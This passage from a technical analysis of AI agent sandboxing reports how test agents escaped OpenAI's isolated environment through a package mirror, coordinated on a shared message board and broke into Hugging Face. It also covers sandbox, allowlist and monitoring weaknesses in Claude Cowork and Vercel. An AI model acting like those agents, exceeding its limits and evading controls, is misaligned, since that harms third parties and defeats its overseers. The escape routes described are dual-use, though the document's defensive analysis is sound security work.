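The researchers ran the test on their own Mac. Accomplish AI put the number of people running local sessions on Macs, and so exposed to the flaw, at about 500,000. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026), an analysis by a threat-intelligence company, found no confirmed attacks on real users. It also noted that the researchers had not listed the affected versions of Cowork or established whether the Windows version had the same problem.

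The broad share gave the guest excess authority. Access to the host's files didn't require a bug in the virtio-fs server, because Cowork had configured it to share the disk. The host granted access to nearly everything and relied on the guest to hide most of it, so the restriction existed only inside the guest, as with BoxLite's read-only directories.

### What "visible" meant

The finding seems to contradict Anthropic's statement that nothing else on the host was visible, but the two can be partly reconciled. The rest of the Mac was not visible from the ordinary user account in which the agent's code ran. Anthropic's statement also described the first version of Cowork, and the researchers gave no version numbers, so the broad share may have been added later.

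But Anthropic had set a higher standard in the same article. The virtual machine was supposed to protect users even if Claude behaved in a misaligned way, and to ensure that Claude could damage only the folder, at least until the user added connectors to other services. The article also distinguished mechanisms that hold even against a process with root access inside the virtual machine from those that don't. A reader would reasonably have assumed that the limit on shared folders would hold, but it didn't on the version that Accomplish AI tested.

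The software developer Simon Willison (2026) had praised the article when it appeared, because sandbox makers rarely document their products well enough for anyone to know how far to trust them. He was right to want such documentation, and Anthropic's is unusually detailed. Still, the most useful detail about a shared folder is which directory the host exports, and an accurate description of what the agent normally sees can omit it.

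Convenience is a likely reason for the broad share. Users connect folders as they need them, sometimes in the middle of a task. If the host already shares the whole disk, software in the guest can make another folder available immediately. With narrow shares, the host has to add a share for each new folder and may have to restart the guest.

SOCRadar recommends replacing the broad share with shares of only the connected folders. It also suggests making them read-only where possible, or having a program on the host handle each file request. Narrow shares would cause users little trouble beyond an occasional delay. Making the whole disk read-only would be a much weaker remedy, because an agent could still read passwords and send them elsewhere.

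### Whether Anthropic fixed it

Anthropic closed the report as "informative", a label companies use for reports they find useful but don't intend to treat as vulnerabilities. According to SOCRadar, Anthropic regarded the researchers' further suggestions as defence in depth, meaning extra protection in case another layer fails. The next release of Cowork ran sessions in Anthropic's cloud by default.

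News reports disagreed about whether this was a fix. The Hacker News' *Virtualization* page says that the users were affected "prior to it being patched". OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, says that Anthropic addressed the issue. However, The Next Web, citing The Hacker News, says that Anthropic closed the report without a direct fix. It adds that people who still ran Cowork locally remained exposed unless they tightened its configuration. TechRadar also advises local users to tighten the configuration.

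The second account is more convincing because it explains what changed. Running a session in the cloud removes the route to the Mac's disk through a local guest, but it doesn't protect sessions that still run locally. Updating the guest's software might close one way of gaining root, but another such flaw would expose the same files if the host still shared them. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, as it stood in October 2026, describes the local virtual machine in almost the same words as the June guide and announces no change to the share.

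Anthropic's classification is hard to defend, although many security teams would agree that a flaw in the Linux kernel is not a flaw in a product that runs Linux. But anyone designing for an agent with guest root has to consider what that agent could reach next, which here was most of the user's files.

### Cloud sessions by default

In a cloud session, the agent loop and all code run on Anthropic's servers, in a sandbox that Anthropic creates for the session and destroys afterwards. A proxy outside the sandbox filters its network access, so an agent with root in the sandbox cannot simply switch the filter off. In local sessions, Anthropic's documentation says, the virtual machine enforces its own filter.

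The agent can still use files on the user's computer, but the two no longer share a file system. The sandbox sends each request through Anthropic to the Claude Desktop application, which checks it against the user's permissions and the list of connected folders. Harmonic Security reports that Cowork also refuses access to SSH keys, Google and Amazon cloud credentials, and command-line configuration files. An attacker with root access in the sandbox has no direct way around these checks, but a bug in the desktop application could still expose the computer.

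This arrangement has its own drawbacks. Any local file that Claude opens goes to Anthropic's servers for processing, which some companies won't accept. The agent can't reach local files if the computer is off or the application is closed. Scheduled tasks that don't need those files can run with the laptop shut, but Harmonic Security points out that hidden instructions in a source they read could then take effect repeatedly with nobody watching.

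Company rules for managed computers still govern what a cloud session can obtain through the desktop application, but not what it does on Anthropic's servers. Administrators have to set separate rules for that, including which websites a session may contact.

Anthropic has since reduced the role of local sessions further. On its Pro and Max plans for individuals, the only tasks that still run on a user's device are those started there before October 6, 2026. Companies' existing desktop installations can still run sessions locally. According to Harmonic Security, cloud sessions are on by default for the Team plan but off for the larger Enterprise plan. The local virtual machine, and any share that comes with it, may therefore matter most at large companies that keep the default settings.

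Anthropic is also merging Cowork with its ordinary chat service for individual users. Anthropic says Claude will decide whether to answer a request quickly or start a longer task. This makes the product simpler, but users may find it harder to tell when a question has turned into work on their files. Anthropic notes in its safety advice that isolation restricts where Claude's code runs, but not what Claude reads or does. A cloud agent with access to someone's email can still act on malicious instructions in a message.

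### What a company's security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their computers. It records which programs run, which files they change and which addresses they contact, and it alerts the security team to anything suspicious. When Cowork runs code in a local guest, an EDR program on the host can detect one large hypervisor process but not the programs running inside it.

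This results from the isolation that contains the agent, so Anthropic can't simply fix it as a bug. Anthropic says in its article that business customers raised the problem while evaluating Cowork, and it advises other developers to discuss it early. Armadin complained more broadly that local virtual machines used to be a tool for developers, and that installing one on every office worker's computer gives attackers many more places to hide.

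Anthropic's first remedy was to let administrators collect event logs through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such records. Anthropic acknowledges that these logs show activity after the fact and do not provide live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork activity still did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or its Compliance API, which gives business customers records of their employees' Claude use.

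Harmonic Security reports that Enterprise customers have been able to retrieve full Cowork transcripts through the Compliance API since August 26, although the separate audit log still omits Cowork. The API's activity feed starts only when a customer turns it on, so a company that turns it on after an incident will have no earlier activity to examine. Organizations that have enabled Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law get no records of local sessions from the API.

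A transcript also records different information from EDR. It can show what an employee asked for and which commands the agent chose to run, but it may miss what a malicious program did after one of those commands started it.

Security software on the host may be able to see changes to shared files, because those changes pass through a program there. SOCRadar advises companies to look for unexpected changes outside the connected folders during or soon after a local session. That check might have revealed the files written in the SharedRoot demonstration. Reads would be harder to detect, because reading a file doesn't change it and many security teams don't record every file a program opens.

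Moving the agent loop and MCP servers to the host probably improved visibility, because ordinary security tools can monitor them there. The move to the cloud reduced it, because EDR programs run on the company's own computers and can monitor only the requests that reach the desktop application, not the rest of what happens in a sandbox on Anthropic's servers.

A company could install monitoring software inside each local guest, if Anthropic allowed it. That software would need a channel to report its findings, and an agent with guest root could disable it. Armadin advises organizations that don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, which also removes the Windows service. Those that do need it can restrict which programs may run on the host, but this makes more work for their administrators whenever an employee wants to install something new.

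## The package mirror in OpenAI's 2026 security incident

Claude Cowork exposed users' files because its host shared too much of the disk. In July 2026, OpenAI had a more damaging failure, in a network channel. The company was testing AI agents in an environment with no direct internet access, but it gave them a service for installing software. The agents escaped through that service and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

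The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mostly covers the agents' conduct between July 7 and July 13 and does not cover OpenAI's repairs.

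### The test environment and its mirror

OpenAI ran its training and testing jobs in containers, with a separate environment for each run. An agent could use a shell, Python and sometimes a browser. Controls outside the container determined what the agent could reach on the network, and the settings varied by job. In the tests that led to the incident, the agent's sandbox ran inside what OpenAI calls a parent virtual machine.

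The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from doing such work, because it wanted to measure the agents' full capability. An internal research model, trained to be persistent and never intended for release, was responsible for most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running with reduced safeguards, was responsible for less of it.

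These agents still needed software packages, the ready-made libraries and tools that programmers normally download from public registries. OpenAI therefore ran a package mirror, a server on its own network that fetches packages from the registries and keeps copies. The mirror used JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI hosted itself. Some other jobs could also read web pages through a separate service, WebCache.

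A mirror looks much safer than open internet access. The agent contacts one internal server, where the operator can apply rules and keep records, whereas an agent with open access can send anything to any server. Installation is also more reliable, because it doesn't depend on every public registry being available. OpenAI wanted to prevent uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited sites, and network activity that nobody could trace to a particular model. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as "highly isolated", with network access limited to installing packages.

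To be useful, the mirror had to answer requests from agents that OpenAI did not trust, interpret packages in many formats, store copies, and contact outside registries when it had no copy. It therefore had the internet access that the agents lacked. Keeping the agents offline depended on the mirror, a large third-party program, rejecting everything except ordinary package requests.

### What made the mirror a risky channel

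The mirror's own internet connection was the most serious weakness. Several of the flaws that agents found were forms of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make a request that the attacker could not make directly. These were implementation flaws that JFrog could fix, but the damage also depended on which sites the mirror could reach. Agents used it to contact sites including a public bug tracker, which a package installer has no need to visit. Evidently nothing restricted the mirror's traffic to package registries, so it also had excess authority.

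Many jobs also logged in to the mirror with the same credential, so researchers did not have to create an account for every container. But sharing the credential must have made it harder to tell which agent had done what, although traceability was one of the design's aims. When agents found a way to turn this ordinary credential into an administrator's, every job that had it could potentially use the same method.

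The package mirror was meant for downloads, but it also accepted writes. OpenAI intended agents in separate runs to be isolated from each other, but they all used the same mirror, so each could read anything another stored there. Agents used it to build what OpenAI calls a message board, where they asked each other for help and shared files, credentials and methods. The shared credential already allowed agents to write, so the first version of the board didn't require a software flaw.

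JFrog and METR explain this weakness differently. In *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), JFrog blames an upload credential "left behind", which would make OpenAI's configuration the problem. According to METR, agents could leave messages with only the permissions needed to install packages, and Artifactory isn't designed to stop its users from communicating. JFrog has an obvious interest in its own explanation, but both may be right, because OpenAI removed the shared credential in early July and METR studied a board that agents created afterwards.

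Writing to a mirror can also affect what other users download. In July an agent stored its own software image in the mirror under a trusted image's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it, but if one had, the agent could have run commands in another container without attacking that container directly.

Lampson's rule required the mirror to be either trustworthy or confined itself, but it was neither. Agents could take control of it and use it to reach places they could not reach directly.

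### Early signs, April to June

Agents first wrote a file to the mirror on April 20, though OpenAI seems to have learned this only in its later investigation. On May 8 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to make the mirror fetch the documents and failed, but the attempt left a file on the mirror.

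Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its environment. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have the file and left a note on the mirror asking for it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had used the mirror to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

That same day, agents in an unrelated job misused WebCache, the other permitted route. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally published and used them to set up a relay on Hugging Face's site for further web requests. OpenAI has found no connection between this activity and the July break-in, but the misuse shows that the mirror wasn't the only approved service agents could use to gain broader access.

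An internal team noticed the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, but this did not lead to a wider response. The leaders who handled the July outage still did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have prompted action sooner.

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the mirror through a flaw in how it renewed credentials. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan from the research environment that was searching the network for open services. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and to reach other machines. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to stop.

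This was probably the best opportunity to prevent the incident. The responders had already identified the service, the test and the two main kinds of misuse, and the break-in at Hugging Face was two weeks away. Perhaps the hacking looked less alarming because the test measured hacking ability, so the responders had to recognize that the agents were attacking software outside the test.

### The outage and the partial repair

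The agents' heavy use of the mirror crashed it late on July 4. The resulting alert on July 5 got a much stronger response. Investigators found an unauthorized user account, unauthorized additions that could run commands, and other signs that someone had administrator control. OpenAI took the mirror offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version early on July 6. It stopped giving new jobs the shared credential, blocked the parts of the mirror that contained the known flaw and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

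The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. OpenAI had fixed the flaw behind the administrator access but had not recognized that the agents' communication and internet access were separate problems. Agents in different runs still shared one mirror, which could still reach the internet.

At first the repairs seemed to work. Agents tried three times to reach outside addresses on July 6 and failed each time. OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, agents reached the public bug tracker through the rebuilt mirror, about three hours after the start of the earliest new run that METR examined.

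By that evening the agents also had a new message board, in a part of the mirror they could still write to. OpenAI points out that the research model had been trained while the earlier board and internet route existed. Erasing the messages therefore did not remove whatever the model had learned from using that board and route. Restarting a guest from a clean image has the same limitation, because it removes an attacker's files but leaves the model unchanged.

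### Out through the permitted service

On July 9, an agent gained root access in the parent virtual machine around its sandbox, and later that night a second agent did the same. In an ordinary virtual machine, this access would be guest root. The second agent then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked the connection.

Those controls were outside the agent's reach, so it could not switch them off even with root access in the virtual machine. The agent then reached the internet by exploiting the mirror, which the controls allowed it to contact. Willison (2026) quotes a later timeline by Hugging Face that describes the mirror as one of the agent's "primary permitted" routes to the network.

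OpenAI's two accounts agree that the agents needed the mirror to reach the internet, but differ slightly on how they used it. According to the July statement, the agents used the flaw in the mirror to move through the research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. According to the August report, the mirror itself made the outside requests. The August account is probably more reliable because it is more detailed and OpenAI had investigated for another month.

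The agent could send requests to the package mirror from inside its sandbox because it needed the mirror to install software, so a stronger virtual machine would not have closed this route to the internet. Taking over the virtual machine may have given the agent more freedom to work, but other agents had reached the internet through the mirror a day earlier.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tests. On July 10 one of them found 14 working user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. On July 11 agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain internal credentials and then run commands on a server. In less than 13 hours they went from a single container to administrator-level access across several clusters. They eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and copied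 four private code repositories and some private data.

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Agents could share what they found, so one agent's discovery of a credential or flaw could help hundreds of others. METR believes the group accomplished things that even a very long-running agent could not have done alone. A security review that considered each sandbox separately would have missed what the agents could do together.

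Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, explains that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort security signals, detected the compromise. The company also used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Commercial models refused to help because the logs contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers.

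Like the mirror, the entry point at Hugging Face was software that has to handle untrusted input. It processes datasets that strangers upload, and a malicious dataset made it run an attacker's code. Hugging Face fixed the two weaknesses it had identified, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters may run. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and confirmed that its published software was clean.

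Many of the agents had stopped early on July 12, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI still did not know its agents were responsible. It contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

### Detection on July 19

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual use of accounts linked to the mirror. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read hundreds of stored secrets.

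During that attack, agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to escape from a container and gain root access to the host machine. According to OpenAI, the container was one of the mirror's own, which agents could enter because they had already taken over the mirror. The escape shows the risks of a shared kernel and of slow patching, which had also helped the agent in the Trail of Bits test. OpenAI treats the escape as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face, which began when agents reached the internet on July 8.

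Agents from another internal model regained administrator access to the mirror that day. They used a stolen signing key and other material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's storage. Discarding the guest after each task offers little protection if an attacker can save tools on a shared service where a later guest can retrieve them.

On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the address of OpenAI's mirror in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

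### Changes to the guest and the channel

In an emergency response on July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, required every job in the research environment to run in a microVM, and at first denied the jobs all outbound network access. It also cut their access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from that environment. Longer-term changes followed, mainly for jobs that run untrusted code or carry high risk.

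| Change | What it addresses | Likely effect on the July route |
|---|---|---|
| Run jobs in microVMs | Guest | Makes it harder to reach the host, but leaves any permitted service available |
| Remove the package mirror | Channel | Closes the route, and takes away on-demand installation |
| Enforce network rules at both the sandbox and the cluster | Channel | Helps if one layer fails, but not if both allow a vulnerable service |
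| Isolate, restrict or replace supporting services | Channel | Limits what an agent gains by taking over a service |
| Forbid indirect as well as direct internet access for high-risk jobs | Channel | Rules out a service that can fetch from any site on an agent's behalf |

MicroVMs are a sensible response to the July 19 escape, provided OpenAI also uses them for supporting services. OpenAI appears to intend this, since it plans stronger sandboxes both for code that models write and for software "that could be compromised while processing model outputs," a category that includes the package mirror.

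On July 19, agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's cloud network and created new public entry points to it. OpenAI now puts independent network controls at the sandbox and in the wider cluster, and tries to prevent a compromised job or service from changing its own boundaries. Separate controls help because if the same system runs a job and enforces its network rules, an attacker who takes over that system controls both. But if researchers need a service, they will have to permit it at both layers.

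Restricting the supporting services addresses the original problem most directly. High-risk jobs are now allowed to use only a service that supplies cached internet content, and only for particular tasks. An agent that takes over such a service gains much less if the service cannot fetch live content. Filters that allow only approved domains can restrict a channel further, though they also have weaknesses.

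JFrog fixed the flaws in version 7.161 of Artifactory. ToolsLib (2026) reports that eight published vulnerabilities in that release were credited to OpenAI's findings. According to JFrog's release notes, the flaws could combine into a critical attack when an administrator had enabled anonymous access, which is off by default and unsuitable for production use. OpenAI's timeline records anonymous requests to the rebuilt mirror. OpenAI may have allowed them so that jobs could still install packages after losing the shared credential. If so, removing the credential made the Artifactory flaws more dangerous.

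In early July, OpenAI had a rebuilt mirror running within hours of opening its investigation, and agents got through it less than two days later by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. These events suggest that JFrog is wrong to argue that the speed of repairs is now the most important factor in security. Patching quickly is still worthwhile, but it could not have made up for the mirror's unrestricted connection to the internet.

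OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. It estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI improved the monitor using knowledge of this incident. An alert would also have needed a better response than the one on June 27. Responders must now pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

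### What the repairs cost and how well they held

In its July statement, OpenAI acknowledged that stricter controls came "at the cost of research velocity". It later described substantial engineering work and delays, with some research resuming only slowly. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and a continuing hold on the largest planned training run. These disruptions did not all result from losing the package mirror, as OpenAI was also worried about the hacking ability of its forthcoming Astra model.

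*Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that some outside experts wanted to go further. They said that ordinary network restrictions may no longer be enough for the most capable models, and that tests may need an environment completely cut off from other networks. Such isolation would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, but it would not by itself have stopped agents from communicating, because a shared server can carry messages between them without an internet connection.

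OpenAI moved in that direction. On October 23, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments with several layers of isolation, which the company had tested by having its strongest models attack them. The tests revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. In July, agents had already found unapproved paths to the internet and ways to communicate, so the first round of repairs had apparently not fixed those two problems. The virtual machine escapes were new, since the July 19 escape was from a container. It is encouraging that OpenAI looked for these failures, although it was assessing its own defences.

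In an offline environment, researchers also have to work out which packages and data each task needs and copy them in beforehand. Anything they forget will be missing. Missing resources led agents to probe the mirror in May, as did tasks with no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken or impossible task, or to stop safely, instead of looking for another way to finish it.

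## Network filters that approve destinations: Claude Cowork and Vercel Sandbox

OpenAI's network controls let its agents contact the package mirror because the mirror was an approved destination. Other egress allowlists have the same limitation. They can block a guest from reaching unapproved servers, but they often can't detect what it does with the approved ones.

Filters that approve destinations are still worth having. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, testing the company's defences, tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt told the agent to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside server. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of those runs. The instructions came from the user, so the model had little basis for treating them as malicious. A filter that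 blocked unknown destinations would still have stopped the upload.

### How an allowlist decides

Suppose an operator has approved api.example.com, and a program in the guest tries to send it a request over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that most web services use. A filter can check the connection at up to four points.

The program first looks up the server's name to get its numeric address. The filter can refuse to look up names that aren't on the list, but at this stage it has no information about the request that will follow. Lookups can also leak data, because the guest chooses the name and the query may reach an attacker's server. *Cracks in the Bedrock* (Hadad, 2026) showed that this was possible in the sandbox of AgentCore, Amazon's service for running AI agents.

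Next, the program connects and sends the name of the server it wants to reach. This name, called the Server Name Indication (SNI), is normally unencrypted, so the filter can compare it with the list without decrypting anything. But the guest writes the SNI, and the encrypted request that follows contains its own hostname. The cloud company Vercel warns in its *Sandbox firewall* documentation that the two names may differ. If the server accepts the mismatch, the request may reach a different site on the same infrastructure. Many providers reject such requests, but Vercel's filter does not block them by default.

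The server then presents a certificate to prove that it controls the name, and the program in the guest normally checks that certificate. TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol, encrypts the certificate, so a filter that only forwards traffic can't read it. Even a filter that could read it could identify only the server that was answering, not the customer account that would receive the data.

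Some filters decrypt the request. The filter presents a certificate that the guest trusts in place of the server's, and makes its own encrypted connection to the real server. It can then check the type of request, the page or function requested, and any access key. It still needs a rule for which keys and functions to allow.

Vercel Sandbox runs each customer's code in a Firecracker microVM. According to *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), the sandbox's network filter runs on the host, where root in the guest can't reach it, and intercepts the guest's outgoing connections and name lookups. The filter decrypts traffic only for domains where the customer has set rules about the requests themselves.

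### Files sent through Anthropic's own domain

Claude Cowork's allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's API. A malicious file could therefore make the agent upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's account, and Claude used that key for the uploads. Someone outside Anthropic reported the problem.

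The filter would have made the same decision after checking the name lookup, the SNI and the certificate, because the files were going to Anthropic. Only the key, which was inside the encrypted request, showed that they were going to the wrong account.

Anthropic wrote that there was nothing anomalous for its model-level defences to catch. That is true of the February exercise but less convincing here, because the instructions were hidden in a file and came with a stranger's key. Still, no model catches every attack. On one test of such hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with one attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and adapted to its responses.

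The fix was a proxy that decrypts traffic to Anthropic's interface and passes only requests carrying the token issued to that virtual machine for the session, rejecting any other key. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere for the guest.

This proxy runs inside the guest because, according to Anthropic, the source of a request can be determined only within the virtual machine. Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program, and the attacker's key was valid. This is a good reason not to do the check on Anthropic's servers, but it doesn't rule out doing it on the user's computer. Software on the host could presumably identify the guest's token and make the same comparison.

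The proxy's location inside the guest matters because an agent with guest root could disable it. The proxy should stop an agent that follows malicious instructions as an ordinary user, which was enough for the attack Anthropic described. It is much less reliable against an attacker who also gains root, as the SharedRoot researchers later did. But a proxy on the host would have had to interpret hostile traffic on the user's own machine, and Anthropic would probably have needed separate Mac and Windows versions.

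Vercel's filter shows that a host can set the credentials in a guest's requests. For domains the customer chooses, the filter adds or replaces the credential in each request after the request leaves the guest. If the customer's rule covers every request to a domain, the filter should overwrite any key an attacker sends in the header that the rule sets.

Anthropic could also have given Cowork a separate hostname that accepted only session tokens. The filter could then have approved that hostname without decrypting the traffic, provided the server rejected requests meant for Anthropic's other services. But this works only for a company that controls the server, and a sandbox maker can't ask GitHub for a separate hostname for each customer.

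### What an approved domain allows

Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is a "capability grant". Approving a domain gives the guest access to every function available through it, including any the operator didn't have in mind. Anthropic's domain was approved so that Cowork could consult the model, but this also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

This seems right for filters that check only names, and it may understate the problem, because an approved server can sometimes contact other servers, as OpenAI's package mirror did. In October 2026 the security startup AIR reported a similar weakness in Vercel Sandbox.

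According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the weakness involved how servers handle certificates. Code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server and cause it to contact an attacker's server. That second request could carry data out of the sandbox. The sandbox never contacted the attacker's server directly, so the filter had no forbidden connection to block.

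Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, told Smalley that the leak was very hard to patch and that Vercel had said it needed time because it was not yet clear how to do so. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment and had no patch when the article appeared on October 13. AIR had found no evidence of real attacks but could not rule them out, because the weakness seemed to have existed for a long time. AIR has a commercial interest in alarming companies about their agents, but Vercel's reported reply suggests that it took the finding seriously.

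Decrypting the traffic might help, because the guest's connection would end at the filter and the approved server might never receive the certificate. But decryption would interfere with services that use certificates to identify their customers.

Anthropic's conclusion applies less well to filters that decrypt requests, because these filters can allow some functions of a domain and refuse others. For example, an operator could let an agent query a model but not upload files. The rules are easy to get wrong, though. In Vercel's system, a rule that adds a credential to certain requests does not block the rest, which go to the approved domain unchanged. To block them, the operator must add a final rule that rejects everything the earlier rules didn't cover.

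### Custom parts and mature parts

Anthropic also concluded, partly from the failure of its own allowlist proxy in the Cowork case, that the parts it built itself were weaker than established isolation software.

That case is weaker evidence than Anthropic suggests. A mature commercial filter with the same list would also have let the files through, unless someone had configured it to check the account as well. The mistake was in deciding what to allow, and a company has to decide that for its own product no matter who writes the filter.

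A bug in another Anthropic component supports the claim better. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* reports that Anthropic's sandbox software did not properly enforce its network restrictions when the list of allowed domains was empty. A developer who approved no destinations, apparently the strictest setting, could therefore get a sandbox that let traffic out. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. Vercel's filter, by contrast, blocks all outgoing traffic when its policy is empty.

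Docker also had a flaw in a custom part. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) reports that a malicious update to an agent kit, a third-party add-on the user had already approved, could redirect the user's access keys to an attacker's server. Docker has fixed the flaw.

But mature parts failed too. PwnEscape is a flaw in Linux networking code that is older and more widely used than any agent sandbox. Paulos Yibelo found it during a hacking challenge for which Vercel had set aside $1 million. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that he read host memory from inside Vercel's live sandboxes, about 32 bytes per packet sent. Yibelo's company found no misconfiguration in Vercel's setup. Vercel said nobody in the challenge had shown they could read customers'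 files or secrets. The kernel's developers released what they describe as a partial fix.

Anthropic's claim also rests on one company's experience with three products. Its staff had focused their review on the newer parts, so they were more likely to find problems there. Anthropic published the claim in May 2026, before PwnEscape and that year's serious KVM flaws became public. Using well-tested isolation software is still good advice, but the record no longer supports assuming it won't fail.

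### What stricter filtering costs

| Network policy | Would it have stopped the Cowork upload? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Open access | No | None for the user |
| Approved names only | No, because Cowork needs Anthropic's domain | Someone has to maintain the list, and unlisted sites don't work |
| Approved names, with decryption and a check on the account | Yes, if the agent can't bypass the filter | Some programs break, and the filter handles private data |
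| No network | Yes | The guest can't install packages or use online services |

To decrypt traffic, the filter needs a certificate authority, an issuer of certificates that programs in the guest are set up to trust. E2B adds its authority to the sandbox's standard list of trusted authorities. Programs that keep their own list will reject the filter's certificates until someone configures them. Cloudflare (2026) creates a separate authority for each sandbox, as Vercel does. This limits the damage if an attacker steals one authority's private key, because other sandboxes don't trust that authority.

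The filter also becomes a more attractive target, since it handles passwords, prompts and source code in readable form. But it can keep credentials out of the guest. For example, Deno gives programs in its sandbox a placeholder instead of the real key. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the real key, but may still be able to misuse the service it unlocks while the sandbox is running.

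Filtering by name can break tools even when the filter doesn't decrypt traffic. Postgres clients start encryption only after they connect, and Vercel says these connections did not work through its filter until it added special support. Unencrypted web traffic has no SNI to check, so customers have to approve it by IP address range. Anything in the guest can then contact any server in the approved range, regardless of the name rules. If a policy lists only address ranges, the guest can also look up any domain name and could leak data through those lookups.

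Lists of approved destinations need updating as services move and projects add dependencies. Entries also need to be precise. In Vercel's system, approving "*.example.com" covers the site's subdomains but not example.com itself. Vercel and Deno both allow all outgoing access by default, so new users don't have to maintain a list, but they have no protection until they write a policy.

A list of approved sites doesn't suit some tasks, such as researching an unfamiliar subject, because nobody can know in advance which websites the agent will need. Asking the user to approve each site would interrupt them constantly, and people soon stop reading such requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts.

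One compromise is to change the policy during the job. Vercel suggests opening the network to install software, closing it before untrusted code runs, and reopening it to send the results once the user approves. The order matters because some packages run their own code during installation. An example in Vercel's documentation downloads packages and then a dataset before closing the network, so a malicious package could still be running when the data arrives. It is safer to close the network before bringing in private data, for example through a file channel. But if the agent later needs another package, someone has to reopen the network while the data is there, or the agent has to work without the package.

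## Coding agents and the host programs that trust their files

A coding agent's job is to change the files in a project folder, which the developer's own programs on the host then open. Network filters do not check these files, and some of the programs run commands they find in them. An agent can therefore affect the host without using the network or breaking out of its sandbox.

### The project folder as a control channel

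A software project usually contains settings as well as source code. An editor may read a list of tasks from the project folder, such as compiling the program, and run some of them automatically. Git, the program that records a project's history, can start helper programs during routine operations. A Python project often includes its own copy of the Python interpreter, which an editor has to find and may run while doing so. Because these settings are stored in the folder, a new colleague can download the project and start work without configuring every tool by hand.

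Settings files make the folder a control channel as well as a file channel, since whoever writes them decides what some host programs will do. Control channels normally carry the user's instructions to the agent, but this one can carry the agent's instructions to programs on the host.

Many coding agents run directly on the developer's computer, in a sandbox that the operating system applies to the agent's process and any process it starts. A typical policy lets the agent read most files but write only in the project folder and temporary directories. The editor and its extensions read the files the agent writes, but they run outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. A virtual machine that shared the project folder with the host would have the same problem.

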